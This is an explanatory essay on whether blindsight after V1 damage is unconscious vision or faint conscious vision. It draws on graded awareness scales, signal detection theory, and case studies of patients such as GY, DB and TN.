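# Is Blindsight Unconscious Vision or Weak Conscious Vision? The Evidence from Graded Awareness Scales

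## What blindsight is and how awareness is measured

Blindsight is the ability of some people with brain damage to respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. The damage lies in the primary visual cortex (V1), an area at the back of the brain that receives most of the visual signals entering the cortex. People who lose V1 on one side report no sight in the opposite half of their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line there and asks them to choose between horizontal and vertical, some answer correctly more often than they would by guessing. The British psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported such results in a patient known as DB, and the word "blindsight" first appeared in print in 1974.

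LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) write in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding* that blindsight has since become the clinical condition that comes up most often in the science of consciousness. When a patient answers correctly about a stimulus but denies having seen it, the answer may come from vision without any experience, or from an experience so weak and strange that the patient does not call it seeing. Since only the patient has access to the experience, what evidence could distinguish the two?

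### The damage and the blind field

Signals from the eyes travel first to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and most then go on to V1, which feeds the other visual areas of the cortex. The V1 on each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, whichever eye the light enters. Neighbouring points in V1 correspond to neighbouring points in the field, so the location and size of an injury determine the location and size of the blindness. Losing all of V1 on one side causes blindness in half the field of both eyes, called homonymous hemianopia. A smaller injury may affect a quarter of the field or a patch. The eyes usually remain healthy.

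Clinicians find the edges of the blind region with perimetry. The patient stares at a central point while spots of light appear one at a time across the field, and signals whenever they see one. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, describes a test of this kind that Stoerig and Barth ran on a patient known as GY. They flashed a bright white spot, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, on a dim white background. GY responded along the vertical midline and in a small cluster at the centre of his gaze. Everywhere else in the blind half, he consistently reported nothing.

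A perimetry map shows where a patient reports seeing a light, which is not necessarily everywhere the visual system can detect one. The standard term for the region where the patient reports no light is the "blind field", and the rest is the "intact field". A patient who responds only when quite sure of having seen a light will produce a larger blind field than someone with the same eyes and brain who responds at the least hint of one. Perimetry alone therefore does not establish that a patient experiences nothing in the blind field.

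Some visual signals reach the cortex without passing through V1. Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022) review two such routes in *The nature of blindsight*. In the first, cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus connect directly to visual areas beyond V1, notably the middle temporal area (MT, also called V5), which processes motion. The second runs from the retina to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to steer the eyes, and then through the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, to the same areas. Both routes seem to matter. In a study of 17 patients with V1 damage, those with blindsight always had intact connections from the geniculate nucleus to MT. In monkeys without V1, temporarily silencing the geniculate nucleus abolished responses to stimuli in the blind field, and in two other macaques, blocking the input from the colliculus to the pulvinar made performance worse. These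 findings give a reasonable account of how the information gets through, but they leave open whether any experience comes with it.

### The patients

Much of the argument rests on a handful of patients, identified in the literature by their initials. One of them, DB, had a malformation of the blood vessels at the back of the right hemisphere. Surgeons removed it in 1973, when he was about 33, and the excision extended about 6 cm forward from the rear tip of the brain. Afterwards, he reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. Phillips notes that metal clips in DB's brain have prevented anyone from mapping the lesion carefully. This gap matters because a surviving island of V1 could explain some of what DB could do.

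GY is the most studied blindsight patient. When he was eight, a traffic accident caused a bleed that destroyed nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere, sparing a small portion that serves the centre of gaze. He told an interviewer that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts". His lesion is much better documented than DB's. However, brain imaging indicates that his visual connections have reorganised considerably since childhood, so findings from GY may not apply to someone who has a stroke at sixty.

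The two main patients in the graded-scale studies both lost part of their sight as adults. GR, a woman of 31, had a bleed in the left occipital lobe, which contains V1. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing*, tested her after about three weeks of rehabilitation. An eye examination had by then found that her eyes were healthy but that she was cortically blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field. Her condition had not changed a year later. SL had a stroke that destroyed all of V1 in her left hemisphere and left her with no reported sight on the right. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016) gives her age as 45 and reports tests done about 65 months after the stroke, so she was about 40 when it happened.

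### One question about the stimulus, another about the experience

An experimenter can ask a patient what was on the screen, or whether the patient saw it. Psychologists call the first question an objective measure because the experimenter can score the answers as right or wrong. They call the second a subjective measure because nobody can check the answers against anything outside the patient. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, point out that these names describe the kind of task, not what the person perceives. "Was it a square or a diamond?" and "Could you see whether it was a square or a diamond?" may draw on the same impression.

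*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* (Overgaard and Mogensen, 2014) describes how Weiskrantz and his colleagues first had DB move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed. His eye movements matched the light's location only weakly. When he reached for the location with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one, again better when they were larger. Scientific American reports that DB was astonished because he had thought his guesses were random.

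Weiskrantz later asked about experience on every trial. LeDoux, Michel and Lau describe his "commentary keys", which the patient pressed after each answer about the stimulus to indicate whether he had seen it. Researchers could then separate the answers that came with a report of seeing from those that did not.

Researchers define blindsight by the gap between a patient's correct answers and their denials of seeing, because correct answers alone would be evidence of sight and denials alone would be evidence of blindness. Weiskrantz defines it as visual capacity "in the absence of acknowledged awareness". The word "acknowledged" matters, since a patient may fail to acknowledge an experience because there was none or because it seemed too slight to mention. Phillips observes that many later definitions drop the word and refer to vision without awareness. That wording rules out weak conscious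 vision by definition, which is the point in dispute, so the older wording is better.

Patients sometimes report sensing something in the blind field. DB spoke of having "feelings" when stimuli appeared there, and GY described "a feeling of something happening". To account for such reports, Weiskrantz divided blindsight into two types. Patients perform above chance in both, but in type 1 they report no awareness of any kind, while in type 2 they report that something happened but deny having seen it. The type can vary within one patient. GY usually reported awareness of fast-moving, high-contrast stimuli and often reported none for others. Neither type covers Riddoch syndrome, in which patients say they see movement in the blind field but can report nothing else about the moving object.

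Researchers disagree about what a type 2 feeling is. Weiskrantz and others took it to be something like bare knowledge that an event had occurred, with no visual character, while Stoerig and Barth, among others, took it to be weak vision. The disagreement matters because Overgaard and Mogensen say that all or most blindsight patients have reported vague experiences of this sort. If these feelings are visual, type 2 blindsight is weak conscious vision, and only type 1 can support the case for unconscious vision.

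### The Perceptual Awareness Scale

Most experiments have asked about experience with a binary question, where the answers are either "seen" and "not seen" or "seen" and "guessed". A person with a faint impression then has to round it up to "seen" or down to "not seen", and the data do not show which way they rounded. This problem has arisen in practice. GR and SL both looked like type 1 patients under binary report, but both reported faint experiences when given a graded scale.

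Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard devised the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS) in the late 1990s and published it in 2004. They had healthy participants build the scale because they did not want to decide for other people how many degrees of seeing there are. Triangles, circles and squares appeared for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, each followed by a mask, a second image that cuts short the processing of the first. Participants had to identify each figure's shape, colour and position and create categories for how clearly they had seen each of these features. Overgaard and Sandberg (2021), in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*, recall telling participants that they could use two steps or a hundred. Some began with six but found that they could not tell adjacent steps apart. According to Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring consciousness*, all five participants ended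 with four steps, whose labels differed somewhat but whose meanings they agreed on.

There were only five participants, and the experimenters had suggested the two end points, so the agreement is mostly about how many steps belong in between. Even that number can depend on the stimuli. Overgaard and Sandberg mention a later experiment with simple shapes in which pilot participants had trouble telling the two middle steps apart, so the researchers merged them. The four-step version still became the standard. The table gives its 2004 wording, as Schmidt and Biafora reprint it, beside the fuller explanation that Overgaard and Sandberg now recommend.

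| Step | Wording of 2004 | Explanation in Overgaard and Sandberg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No experience | "No impression of the stimulus"; all answers are "mere guesses" | Not the faintest sensation, and no feeling that there might have been something |
| 2. Brief glimpse | "A feeling that something has been shown", with no content the person could specify | Something was there, but the person has no clue what |
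| 3. Almost clear experience | "Ambiguous experience of the stimulus", with some aspects more vivid than others; the person is almost certain of the answer | A somewhat blurry experience, with some idea of what it was |
| 4. Clear experience | "Non-ambiguous experience of the stimulus"; "No doubt in one's answer" | The person sees the whole stimulus without difficulty |

The border between the first two steps matters most for blindsight, and it is also the one participants most often get wrong at first. People who have no idea what they saw tend to say they saw nothing, even if they had a sense of something appearing. Overgaard and Sandberg therefore advise at least 40 practice trials, interrupted to ask participants why they chose a particular step. They report that using the labels alone, without this training, produces more apparent unconscious perception.

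Step 2 also resembles type 2 blindsight. In both, the person senses that something occurred but cannot say what. A researcher using the PAS counts that report as a weak experience of the stimulus, while one using Weiskrantz's scheme counts it as awareness of an event without sight of it, so the same patient's report could be used to support either side of the dispute.

With the PAS, a person rates how clear an experience was, whereas with a confidence rating they judge how likely their answer is to be right. Someone who enters a dark room may be sure the cat is on its usual chair without seeing it, and a birdwatcher may see a warbler clearly but have little confidence about which warbler it is. Sandberg and colleagues add that two people with equally clear experiences may set different standards for calling themselves confident, and that clarity ratings also work where no answer is correct,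 as with an ambiguous figure. However, Schmidt and Biafora point out that the 2004 wording of steps 1, 3 and 4 mentions guessing or certainty as well as experience, so a participant who follows it literally rates both at once. Mazzi and colleagues explained the difference to SL before they tested her, but how well the scale measures awareness is still disputed.

### Sensitivity, criterion and forced choice

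Even a well-made scale records only what people are willing to report. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates how well a person can detect a stimulus from how readily the person reports seeing it.

Suppose you are in the shower and expecting a call. The water makes a varying noise, and now and then it sounds a little like a phone. When the phone does ring, what you hear is more phone-like on average, but the two kinds of moment overlap. Your sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Your criterion, written c, is how phone-like the sound must be before you say "that's the phone". To estimate both, an experimenter needs your hit rate (how often you say yes when the phone is ringing) and your false-alarm rate (how often you say yes when it is not):

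d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The formulas assume that both kinds of moment follow bell curves of equal width and that the criterion stays put. A c of zero means no leaning either way, and a positive c means a leaning towards "no", which researchers call conservative. Here are three invented listeners with the same hearing, on occasions when the phone rings half the time:

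| Listener | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Cautious | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 74% |
| Very cautious | 16% | 0.13% | 2 | 2 | 58% |

The very cautious listener misses five out of six calls. Anyone who went by the percentage of correct answers would wrongly conclude that this person hears much worse than the neutral listener.

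Forced choice avoids most of the problem. The person must pick one of the given options, guessing if necessary. In the two-interval version, the stimulus occurs in one of two periods, and the person says which. The listener in the shower now only has to compare two stretches of noise and name the more phone-like one, without deciding how phone-like a sound must be to deserve a "yes". As Phillips explains, someone can pick the correct interval while judging that each one, taken separately, contained nothing. On the standard equations, the very cautious listener would choose correctly about 92% of the time. The method is nearly, but not completely, free of criterion effects. People can still favour "first" or "second" out of habit, but that habit is unrelated to reluctance to report a faint signal.

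In perimetry, as with the question in the shower, people report whether they detected something, while many of the tests that reveal blindsight are forced-choice tasks. A patient with a usable signal and a very conservative criterion would therefore report seeing nothing in the blind field during perimetry but score well on forced-choice tasks, the pattern that gave blindsight its name. Real patients may or may not be like this, and measuring d′ and c in both kinds of task is one way to find out.

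A high c could reflect either of two thresholds that Derrien and colleagues distinguish. One is a response criterion, a threshold for saying that one saw something, in which case the patient may have had an experience and not reported it. The other is a perceptual criterion, a threshold that a signal must pass before the person experiences anything. If the signal falls below the perceptual criterion, "no" is a true report. The two cases can produce exactly the same hits and false alarms, so a high c doesn't show which threshold is responsible.

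## The case that blindsight is vision without awareness

Research on blindsight grew out of the puzzle that monkeys without V1 can learn to tell some visual stimuli apart, yet people with damage to the same area say they are blind. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, explains that researchers found the remaining vision in people by borrowing methods designed for animals. Monkeys can't say whether they see a light, so experimenters train them to respond to one. Clinicians, however, had been asking patients what they saw. When researchers gave patients a task instead, some also did well, while still saying that they saw nothing. Proponents of the unconscious-vision view think these patients' reports are accurate.

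### The founding experiments

In 1973, Pöppel, Held and Frost tested patients who had lost sight in part of the visual field after damage to the occipital lobe and insisted that they could see nothing there. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits the study with first showing that such patients can locate a stimulus when asked to guess where it is. Derrien and colleagues describe the response as a saccade, a rapid jump of the eyes towards the stimulus. On its own this is modest evidence, because the pathways that steer the eyes can work without awareness in healthy people too.

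The experiments on DB that Weiskrantz and his colleagues published in 1974 were harder to dismiss, because DB could also tell an X from an O, and people don't normally name shapes by reflex. He did better with larger stimuli, as one would expect if visual information was guiding his answers.

Critics suspected that light was reaching the intact field, either by scattering inside the eye or because the patients' gaze wandered. Weiskrantz answers the first objection with results from the optic disc, the natural blind spot in each eye. A person can detect a light aimed at the disc only if the light spreads beyond it. Patients could not detect such a light, but they reliably detected it when it was aimed at the blind field around the disc. Continuous recording of eye position ruled out wandering gaze.

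Surviving islands of V1 were a more serious possibility. Fendrich and colleagues found a patient who showed blindsight only in a patch one degree across (about half the width of a thumb at arm's length), and a brain scan suggested that a little of the patient's V1 remained. Weiskrantz accepts that an island may explain that case. But GY could trace the path of a moving target with his hand anywhere in his blind field, and a search with the same method found no islands. These controls establish that GY was getting information through the blind field, but they cannot show whether he experienced anything.

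### GY and the moving spot

Weiskrantz and his colleagues had GY watch a small spot move through his blind field in one of two directions. He used one pair of keys to report the direction, guessing if necessary, and a pair of commentary keys to report whether he had had any experience, no matter how slight. He was therefore supposed to say "no" only if he had experienced nothing at all.

When the experimenters reduced the contrast by brightening the background, GY reported awareness on far fewer trials but still judged direction very well. He also did well with spots moving more slowly than about 15 degrees per second, though he reported no awareness of them. Michel and Lau (2021), who defend the unconscious-vision view, note in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that patients sometimes score above 90% when discriminating stimuli of which they report little or no awareness.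 Guessing between two options would give 50%.

Some results from the same patient count against unconscious vision. *The Riddoch syndrome* (Zeki and ffytche, 1998) found that GY's ability to discriminate stimuli in the blind field correlated with his awareness of them. The correlation was loose, since either could vary while the other stayed the same. Even in GY, then, the unconscious-vision view depends on the conditions in which awareness and performance don't rise and fall together.

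### TN and the corridor

The most vivid case is a man known as TN, whom Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues describe in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008). Two successive strokes damaged the visual cortex on both sides of his brain and left him clinically blind across his whole visual field. Brain imaging showed no working visual cortex. According to National Geographic's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly with no visual awareness*, he repeatedly failed to spot bright circles of steady or flickering light on a dark screen. But when de Gelder showed him a metre-long rod on a wall, he identified it as horizontal, vertical or diagonal with 100% accuracy.

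The researchers then arranged bins, boxes and tripods along a corridor. According to Hanover College's teaching material on the case, they told TN the corridor was empty and that he would not need his cane. He reluctantly agreed to walk its length, with a researcher behind him in case he stumbled. He walked around the obstacles and hit none of them. De Gelder and colleagues concluded that pathways outside V1 can support sophisticated spatial skills without perceptual awareness.

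TN is useful because he had no intact visual field, so stray light reaching one can't explain his performance. He might have used echoes, but CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly* calls this extremely unlikely, given how quiet the experiment was. There is less evidence about what he experienced than about how he walked. Unlike GY, who used the commentary keys to report on each moving spot, TN did not report on each box, so the claim that he was unaware of the boxes rests on his blindness in general. His failure with the circles of light doesn't settle whether he was aware of the boxes either, because seeing a faint flash is very different from seeing a tripod.

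### From good guesses to unconscious vision

The patients in these cases deny having seen the stimulus and have no reason to lie. They answer voluntarily, yet they are right much more often than chance would predict. If their denials are true, people can voluntarily discriminate between stimuli without being aware of them.

Hardly anyone doubts that the patients are sincere, but there is dispute over whether their denials are true. Defenders point out that GY's instructions covered even the slightest experience. They also cite Weiskrantz's remark, quoted by Michel and Lau, that DB's performance sometimes improved "when conditions were arranged to abolish any acknowledged experience whatever". If DB had been relying on a faint experience, removing it should have made his performance worse. The improvement counts against the degraded-vision view but does not refute it, because new conditions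 can also change how much useful information the stimulus supplies.

Another argument comes from anatomy. Derrien and colleagues observe that the pathways thought to support blindsight also exist in healthy people, where they help the eyes follow a moving object, apparently without awareness. On this account, the injury removes conscious vision and leaves an existing unconscious system in place. That is plausible for someone who loses V1 late in life, but less secure for GY, whose visual connections have reorganised since childhood. A pathway that cannot produce experience in an intact brain might do so in a reorganised one.

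The argument includes the word "voluntarily" because nobody disputes that the body reacts to some light unconsciously. For example, pupils respond to stimuli in the blind field. Michel (2023), in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, says that perception has to belong to the person, not merely to their visual system, and that one sign of this is that the person can use it in decisions, such as sorting stimuli into categories. Forced-choice answers look like decisions of that kind.

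GY's control over his answers had limits, however. Persaud and Cowey gave him an exclusion task, in which he had to report the opposite of what he was shown, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. Derrien and colleagues report that he succeeded at the ordinary version of the task but performed at chance on the reversed one. Someone who is aware of an arrow can easily give the opposite answer, so the failure suggests that GY was not aware of what he was discriminating. But it also makes his correct answers look more automatic, which weakens them as an example of voluntary discrimination.

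### Blindsight compared with dimmed normal sight

In 2009 Weiskrantz considered the suggestion that blindsight is just weakened normal vision. He thought it reasonable, since patients see less fine detail in the blind field than in the intact field, need stronger stimuli and make coarser distinctions between colours. But uniformly weakened vision should be poor for all stimuli, whereas performance in blindsight can be excellent if the experimenter chooses stimuli within the right range, which may be narrow. In one test, the patient GY performed at chance with a soft-edged patch of light, but almost perfectly when the patch appeared and disappeared slightly more abruptly.

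Weiskrantz also argued that blindsight differs from normal sight in kind. Patients can lose sensitivity to colour but keep sensitivity to differences in brightness. Lowering the contrast of a stimulus does not reduce their performance correspondingly. In some tests the blind field has even been more sensitive than the intact one, which is hard to explain if blindsight is only a dimmer version of normal vision. DB also reported seeing after-images, the patches that linger after a stimulus has gone, from stimuli he had not seen.

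These findings are good evidence against the idea that blindsight is just a fainter form of normal sight. They are weaker evidence that it is unconscious, because vision can differ in kind from normal sight and still be conscious, as in colour-blind people. Phillips, the leading recent defender of the degraded-vision view, already accepts a difference in kind, since he calls blindsight "qualitatively" degraded. Of these findings, DB's after-images give the unconscious-vision view the most support. They show that he was willing to report an unusual visual experience, which makes it a little harder to attribute his failure to report seeing the stimuli themselves to general reluctance.

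Weiskrantz considered one more meaning of "degraded": patients might discriminate very well but have only the experience one would expect from a stimulus so weak that it has almost vanished. He replied that this is more or less what "blindsight" means. Anyone who describes the condition this way still has to explain why patients perform so well while acknowledging so little experience.

### No awareness, or much less than expected

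The strong form of the unconscious-vision view is that patients sometimes discriminate stimuli with no awareness at all, as in type 1 blindsight. This is hard to establish because it requires showing that awareness is completely absent. Michel and Lau defend the weaker claim that, for some stimuli in some patients, awareness is far lower than their performance would suggest.

Defenders of this view accept that patients are often aware of fast-moving, high-contrast stimuli. They base their case on faint, single-coloured stimuli that stay still or move slowly, tested in well-studied patients such as GY. They allow that some experience may remain even then, but question whether it explains the patient's correct answers. If GY senses only that something happened, he cannot use that feeling to judge which way a spot moved. They also cite experiments that matched GY's accuracy in the two halves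 of his visual field, in which he still reported awareness far less often on the blind side.

Different results would refute the strong and weaker forms of the claim. If a patient using a graded scale reported a faint glimpse on every correct trial, the strong claim would be false for that patient under those conditions. The same result would not refute the weaker claim if the glimpses were too vague to account for the patient's score.

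Most people with V1 damage do not discriminate well while denying all experience, and one might object that a theory should fit most patients. Michel and Lau reply that true blindsight is rare and that the exceptional cases are the ones that need explaining. Their reasoning is sound, because one solid case is enough to show that people can discriminate without awareness, even if many other patients turn out to have weak experiences.

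There are also ordinary reasons why such cases would be rare. Weiskrantz notes that damage to V1 in humans almost always spreads into neighbouring areas, which may be the ones that blindsight needs. Blindsight also seems to depend on the patient's age when the damage occurred and on the choice of stimulus. Testing takes long, tiring sessions of guessing about things the patient cannot see, so a brief screening of many patients could easily miss blindsight. But when the evidence comes from rare cases, a mistake about one patient can seriously weaken the argument. GY also has a small lesion in the right parietal cortex, and Michel and Lau acknowledge that nobody knows what difference it makes. They add that single patients are hardly ever decisive.

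Recent defences mostly develop the weaker claim. Michel argues that evidence that people are conscious of something does not show that they are conscious of the feature they are judging. Suppose an experimenter briefly flashes a striped patch and asks which way the stripes tilt. A person might consciously see a greyish blob and still get the tilt right from information that never reaches awareness. Michel argues that this is possible, and that researchers who count every reported glimpse as conscious perception of the tilt would never discover it.

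Brogaard and Gatzia (2023), in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, apply similar reasoning to colour. In experiments by Alexander and Cowey, GY could name a stimulus in his blind field as red or green. He explained that the two colours gave him feelings of different intensity when they appeared suddenly. When the experimenters uncovered the colour slowly, he had no such feeling and could not name it. Brogaard and Gatzia conclude that he was aware of an event and inferred the colour from it. They are probably right that GY did not see red. But on their own account a conscious feeling guided his answers, so the case only weakly supports the idea that awareness plays no part in blindsight.

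Blindsight also still serves as a premise in other disputes. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes Michel and Lau using it to argue that consciousness can vary independently of the strength of the signal in the brain. He considers this reply too simple.

### Acting without a prompt

People with blindsight generally show what they can do when an experimenter tells them something is there and asks them to guess. If a thirsty patient had even a dim experience of a glass of water in the blind field, one would expect them to reach for it now and then without being asked. Michel and Lau say there is no evidence that patients use information from the blind field in everyday life, and GY's boyhood collisions with lamp-posts are consistent with this. Defenders can take the lack of spontaneous action as a sign that the patients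 experience nothing to act on.

A very cautious criterion would have the same effect. A patient who does not treat a faint impression as a sign that a glass is there has no reason to reach for it, especially when turning their head would bring the spot into the intact field. The experimenter removes that problem by telling the patient there is something to guess about. Michel and Lau accept that patients are cautious, but attribute this to a strict perceptual criterion that keeps the signal out of experience. Both explanations predict that the patient will not reach for the glass.

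Michel and Lau have a better argument from learning. People can learn to use very unfamiliar experiences, such as those produced by devices that turn images into sounds or touches. If blindsight were merely a strange and faint experience, patients should get better at using it. But after years of living with the condition and taking part in experiments, GY was still poor at telling which of his blind-field answers were correct. Practice should relax an overcautious criterion, so this result gives some support to the unconscious-vision view, although it comes from one patient.

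TN's case complicates the argument from inaction. The experimenters had told him that nothing was in his way, so he was not guessing about obstacles on request, yet he still walked around them. Unlike GY, he had no intact visual field to use. A defender of unconscious vision can say that his walking was guided automatically, and de Gelder has described this kind of vision as serving orienting and doing rather than understanding. But if unprompted action can happen without awareness, its absence in other patients is poor evidence that they are unaware.

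## The case that blindsight is weak conscious vision

Defenders of the degraded-vision view think that patients who sincerely deny seeing anything still have a conscious impression of the stimulus, but one so faint and unlike ordinary sight that the patients don't call it "seeing".

### An older dispute about subliminal perception

Researchers had already had the same argument about healthy people. In experiments such as those Boris Sidis published in 1898, people complained that they could not see dim or distant stimuli, yet they identified them well above chance when they guessed. Sidis concluded that each of us has a "secondary subwaking self" that perceives what the waking self misses. As Phillips recounts, critics such as Charles Eriksen, writing in 1960, gave the simpler explanation that people saw the stimuli weakly, well enough to beat chance but not well enough to say that they saw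 them.

Campion, Latto and Smith (1983) applied this criticism to blindsight in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* Much of their paper concerned scattered light and surviving V1, the two explanations that Weiskrantz later tried to rule out. They tested patients, as well as healthy people whose targets fell in the eye's natural blind spot, and found that participants could perform like blindsight patients using only scattered light. This did not show that scattered light explained the performance of DB or GY.

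Their third explanation, near-threshold vision, has lasted better. They argued that blindsight might be "no more than the effect of using different decision criteria" with degraded vision. Phillips (2016), in *Consciousness and Criterion*, separates two claims in this argument. The first is that perimetry and casual reports are poor evidence that experience is absent, because a cautious person will deny a faint experience. The second is that anyone who scores above chance in forced choice is aware of the stimulus to some extent. The second claim would settle the dispute by definition, so only the first is worth defending.

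In a commentary on the 1983 paper, the philosopher Adam Morton distinguished vision that bypasses V1 from vision without awareness. A patient could have the first and still be aware of what they saw. He noted that some patients described their experiences as unlike seeing, but not as something they were completely unaware of. The degraded-vision view therefore doesn't depend on hidden islands of V1, since GY could have none in his blind field and still experience the stimuli shown there.

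A few critics continued to defend the criterion argument. Overgaard and his colleagues supported it with new evidence in 2008, when GR reported faint experiences on a graded scale, and Phillips developed it into a full account of blindsight.

### One degraded signal and a cautious criterion

Phillips calls his view the qualitatively degraded conscious vision hypothesis. He proposes that a single conscious signal guides everything a patient does voluntarily with a stimulus in the blind field, from choosing between "horizontal" and "vertical" to saying whether anything was there. The injury has weakened this signal and changed its character. Patients deny awareness because they use a conservative response criterion, so most of their experiences fall short of what they would call seeing or being aware.

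The hypothesis covers only deliberate discrimination by human patients, not reflexes. Within that scope, it implies that a patient has some experience whenever they discriminate above chance. On this view, type 1 and type 2 blindsight differ only in whether the patient acknowledges the experience.

The word "qualitatively" allows for the differences in kind that Weiskrantz described. Phillips argues that we should not expect brain damage to weaken vision evenly. After an injury to V1, for example, some of the cells that carry signals out of the eye die selectively. The remaining vision could be patchy and strange, and occasionally better than normal for some narrow purpose.

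### How the same signal yields denial and success

Suppose a patient's sensitivity to a faint spot is d′ = 1.5 and their criterion is c = 1.87. The sensitivity is invented, but the criterion is GY's average in one detection experiment. Phillips points out that GY may have been more cautious than usual in that experiment because it included a second task that discouraged guessing. The function Φ reverses z by turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

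| What the experimenter measures | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" when there is a spot (hits) | Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(−1.12) | 13% |
| "Yes" when there is no spot (false alarms) | Φ(−d′/2 − c) = Φ(−2.62) | 0.4% |
| Correct answers in the yes-no task, with a spot on half the trials | (13% + 99.6%) / 2 | 56% |
| Correct answers in two-interval forced choice | Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.06) | 86% |

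In the yes-no task, this patient misses 87 out of 100 spots and scores only slightly above chance. In forced choice, with a signal of the same strength, they pick the right interval 86 times out of 100. The patient says yes in the first task only when a spot makes a very strong impression, but in the second the spot only has to make a stronger impression than a blank interval.

In about six out of seven forced-choice trials, the patient would say "nothing there" about both intervals because neither would meet their threshold for reporting a stimulus. On those trials, they would still choose the correct interval about 84% of the time.

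The same reasoning applies when the patient has to identify the stimulus. We can plot each impression on a chart, with the evidence for a horizontal line on the x-axis and the evidence for a vertical line on the y-axis. Impressions from blank trials cluster near the origin, and the patient says "I saw a line" only if an impression lands far from it. To choose between horizontal and vertical, however, the patient only needs to judge which evidence is stronger. An impression can be much too close to the origin to count as a sighting and still favor the correct answer.

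These calculations don't show that an unreported signal can be conscious. To support that claim, Phillips imagines paying someone $1 every time they correctly say that a stimulus was present and fining them $100 every time they say so wrongly. With d′ = 1.5 and a stimulus on half the trials, this person would earn most by reporting only about one stimulus in a hundred. Few people would think that the fine had erased the person's experience of the other ninety-nine. The example shows that a strict criterion can keep people from reporting experiences, but not that this happened with GY, who faced no fine and whose "no" may simply have been true.

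### What the hypothesis predicts

Instructions, rewards and fatigue all affect where people set their response criterion. If patients have experiences they don't report, changing the question, the answer options or the patients' motives should lead them to report some of those experiences. In the worked example, lowering the criterion from 1.87 to 0.75 would raise reports of the spot from 13% to 50%.

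False alarms would rise too, from 0.4% to about 7%, so experimenters should include blank trials when they try a more permissive question. If the patient had no signal and the new wording only made them more willing to say "yes", they would say it equally often with or without a spot.

The hypothesis also predicts that awareness will rise with performance if the criterion stays fixed. A stronger signal should produce more correct answers and exceed the criterion more often. Phillips finds both predicted patterns in the published data. Patients have reported more awareness under new wordings and scales, and GY's awareness broadly rose with his accuracy.

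Phillips thinks the unconscious-vision view predicts neither result, because an unconscious signal should stay unreportable however patients are asked about it. This is a fair objection to the claim that losing V1 abolishes all visual experience, but a weaker one to Michel and Lau's view. They accept that patients are often aware of strong stimuli. A fast, bright spot could therefore produce both a better unconscious signal and a conscious one, so awareness and accuracy would rise together on their view too.

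Reports of awareness that appear when only the question changes are stronger evidence, because the stimulus is the same. But in 2016 Phillips allowed that a permissive question might lead patients to exaggerate their awareness, and said it was not yet possible to tell from the evidence whether they had hidden experience or were overstating. He later became more confident because reports, accuracy and patients' own descriptions fit together well, not because any one experiment ruled out overstatement.

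### Why patients might not report what they experience

If the patient GY has weak conscious vision, his high criterion, near 1.87, needs an explanation other than that he had nothing to report. Phillips begins with healthy people, who are also cautious about faint stimuli. In an experiment by Anders Sand with masked stimuli, people with lower sensitivity tended to have higher criteria, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid claiming to see things that weren't there. GY is at the extreme end of this pattern but not far outside it, so only his additional caution needs a special explanation.

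The most convincing part of that explanation concerns what the experience is like. GY's vision in the blind field seems to lack colours, shapes and objects. When an experimenter asks whether he saw anything, he could reasonably say "no" if he takes "anything" to mean an object. Another of Weiskrantz's patients, EY, could reach for a light in his blind field but said that it looked "like nothing at all". Healthy people have similarly described masked stimuli as more like nothing than like a stimulus. GY once said that his awareness score for some low-contrast stimuli should be "minus one or minus two". Phillips takes this as a sign of hidden experience, because complete unawareness doesn't come in degrees. GY may only have meant that the task felt hopeless, but the remark is odd if every such trial was equally blank.

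A patient who compares a vague flicker in the blind field with full, colourful sight in the intact field may not call the flicker "seeing". They may even attribute it to the intact field. If GY senses only that something happened, but not where, he could assume that it happened where he can see.

Navindra Persaud and Hakwan Lau tried to get around the problem of wording by giving GY several philosophical definitions of "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, and asking him whether he had any in his blind field. He said that he did "only very rarely", on very easy trials with very bright stimuli. But Phillips notes that the definitions used examples such as the smell of freshly ground coffee, the taste of pineapple and the sound of loud trumpets. Someone reading them might well conclude that only vivid experiences count, and so not report experiences as faint as GY's.

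A patient may also be using a criterion suited to better eyesight. The patient's criterion in the worked example would be neutral for a stimulus with a d′ of about 5.2, which is almost impossible to miss. A patient who kept their criterion from before the injury, or applied the one from their intact field, would therefore seem extremely cautious in the blind field without having decided to be.

The testing itself could also lead patients to underreport awareness. The experiments are long and dull, and patients who believe they are blind on one side may find them pointless. They could stop checking for faint experiences and say "no" out of habit. GY has thought of himself as blind on the right since he was eight. He has travelled to laboratories around the world, appeared in documentaries and read the research about himself, and much of his scientific importance depends on his being unaware.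 The researchers he knows also have a stake in that interpretation. Phillips doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty, but people in experiments often pick up on what the experimenter expects.

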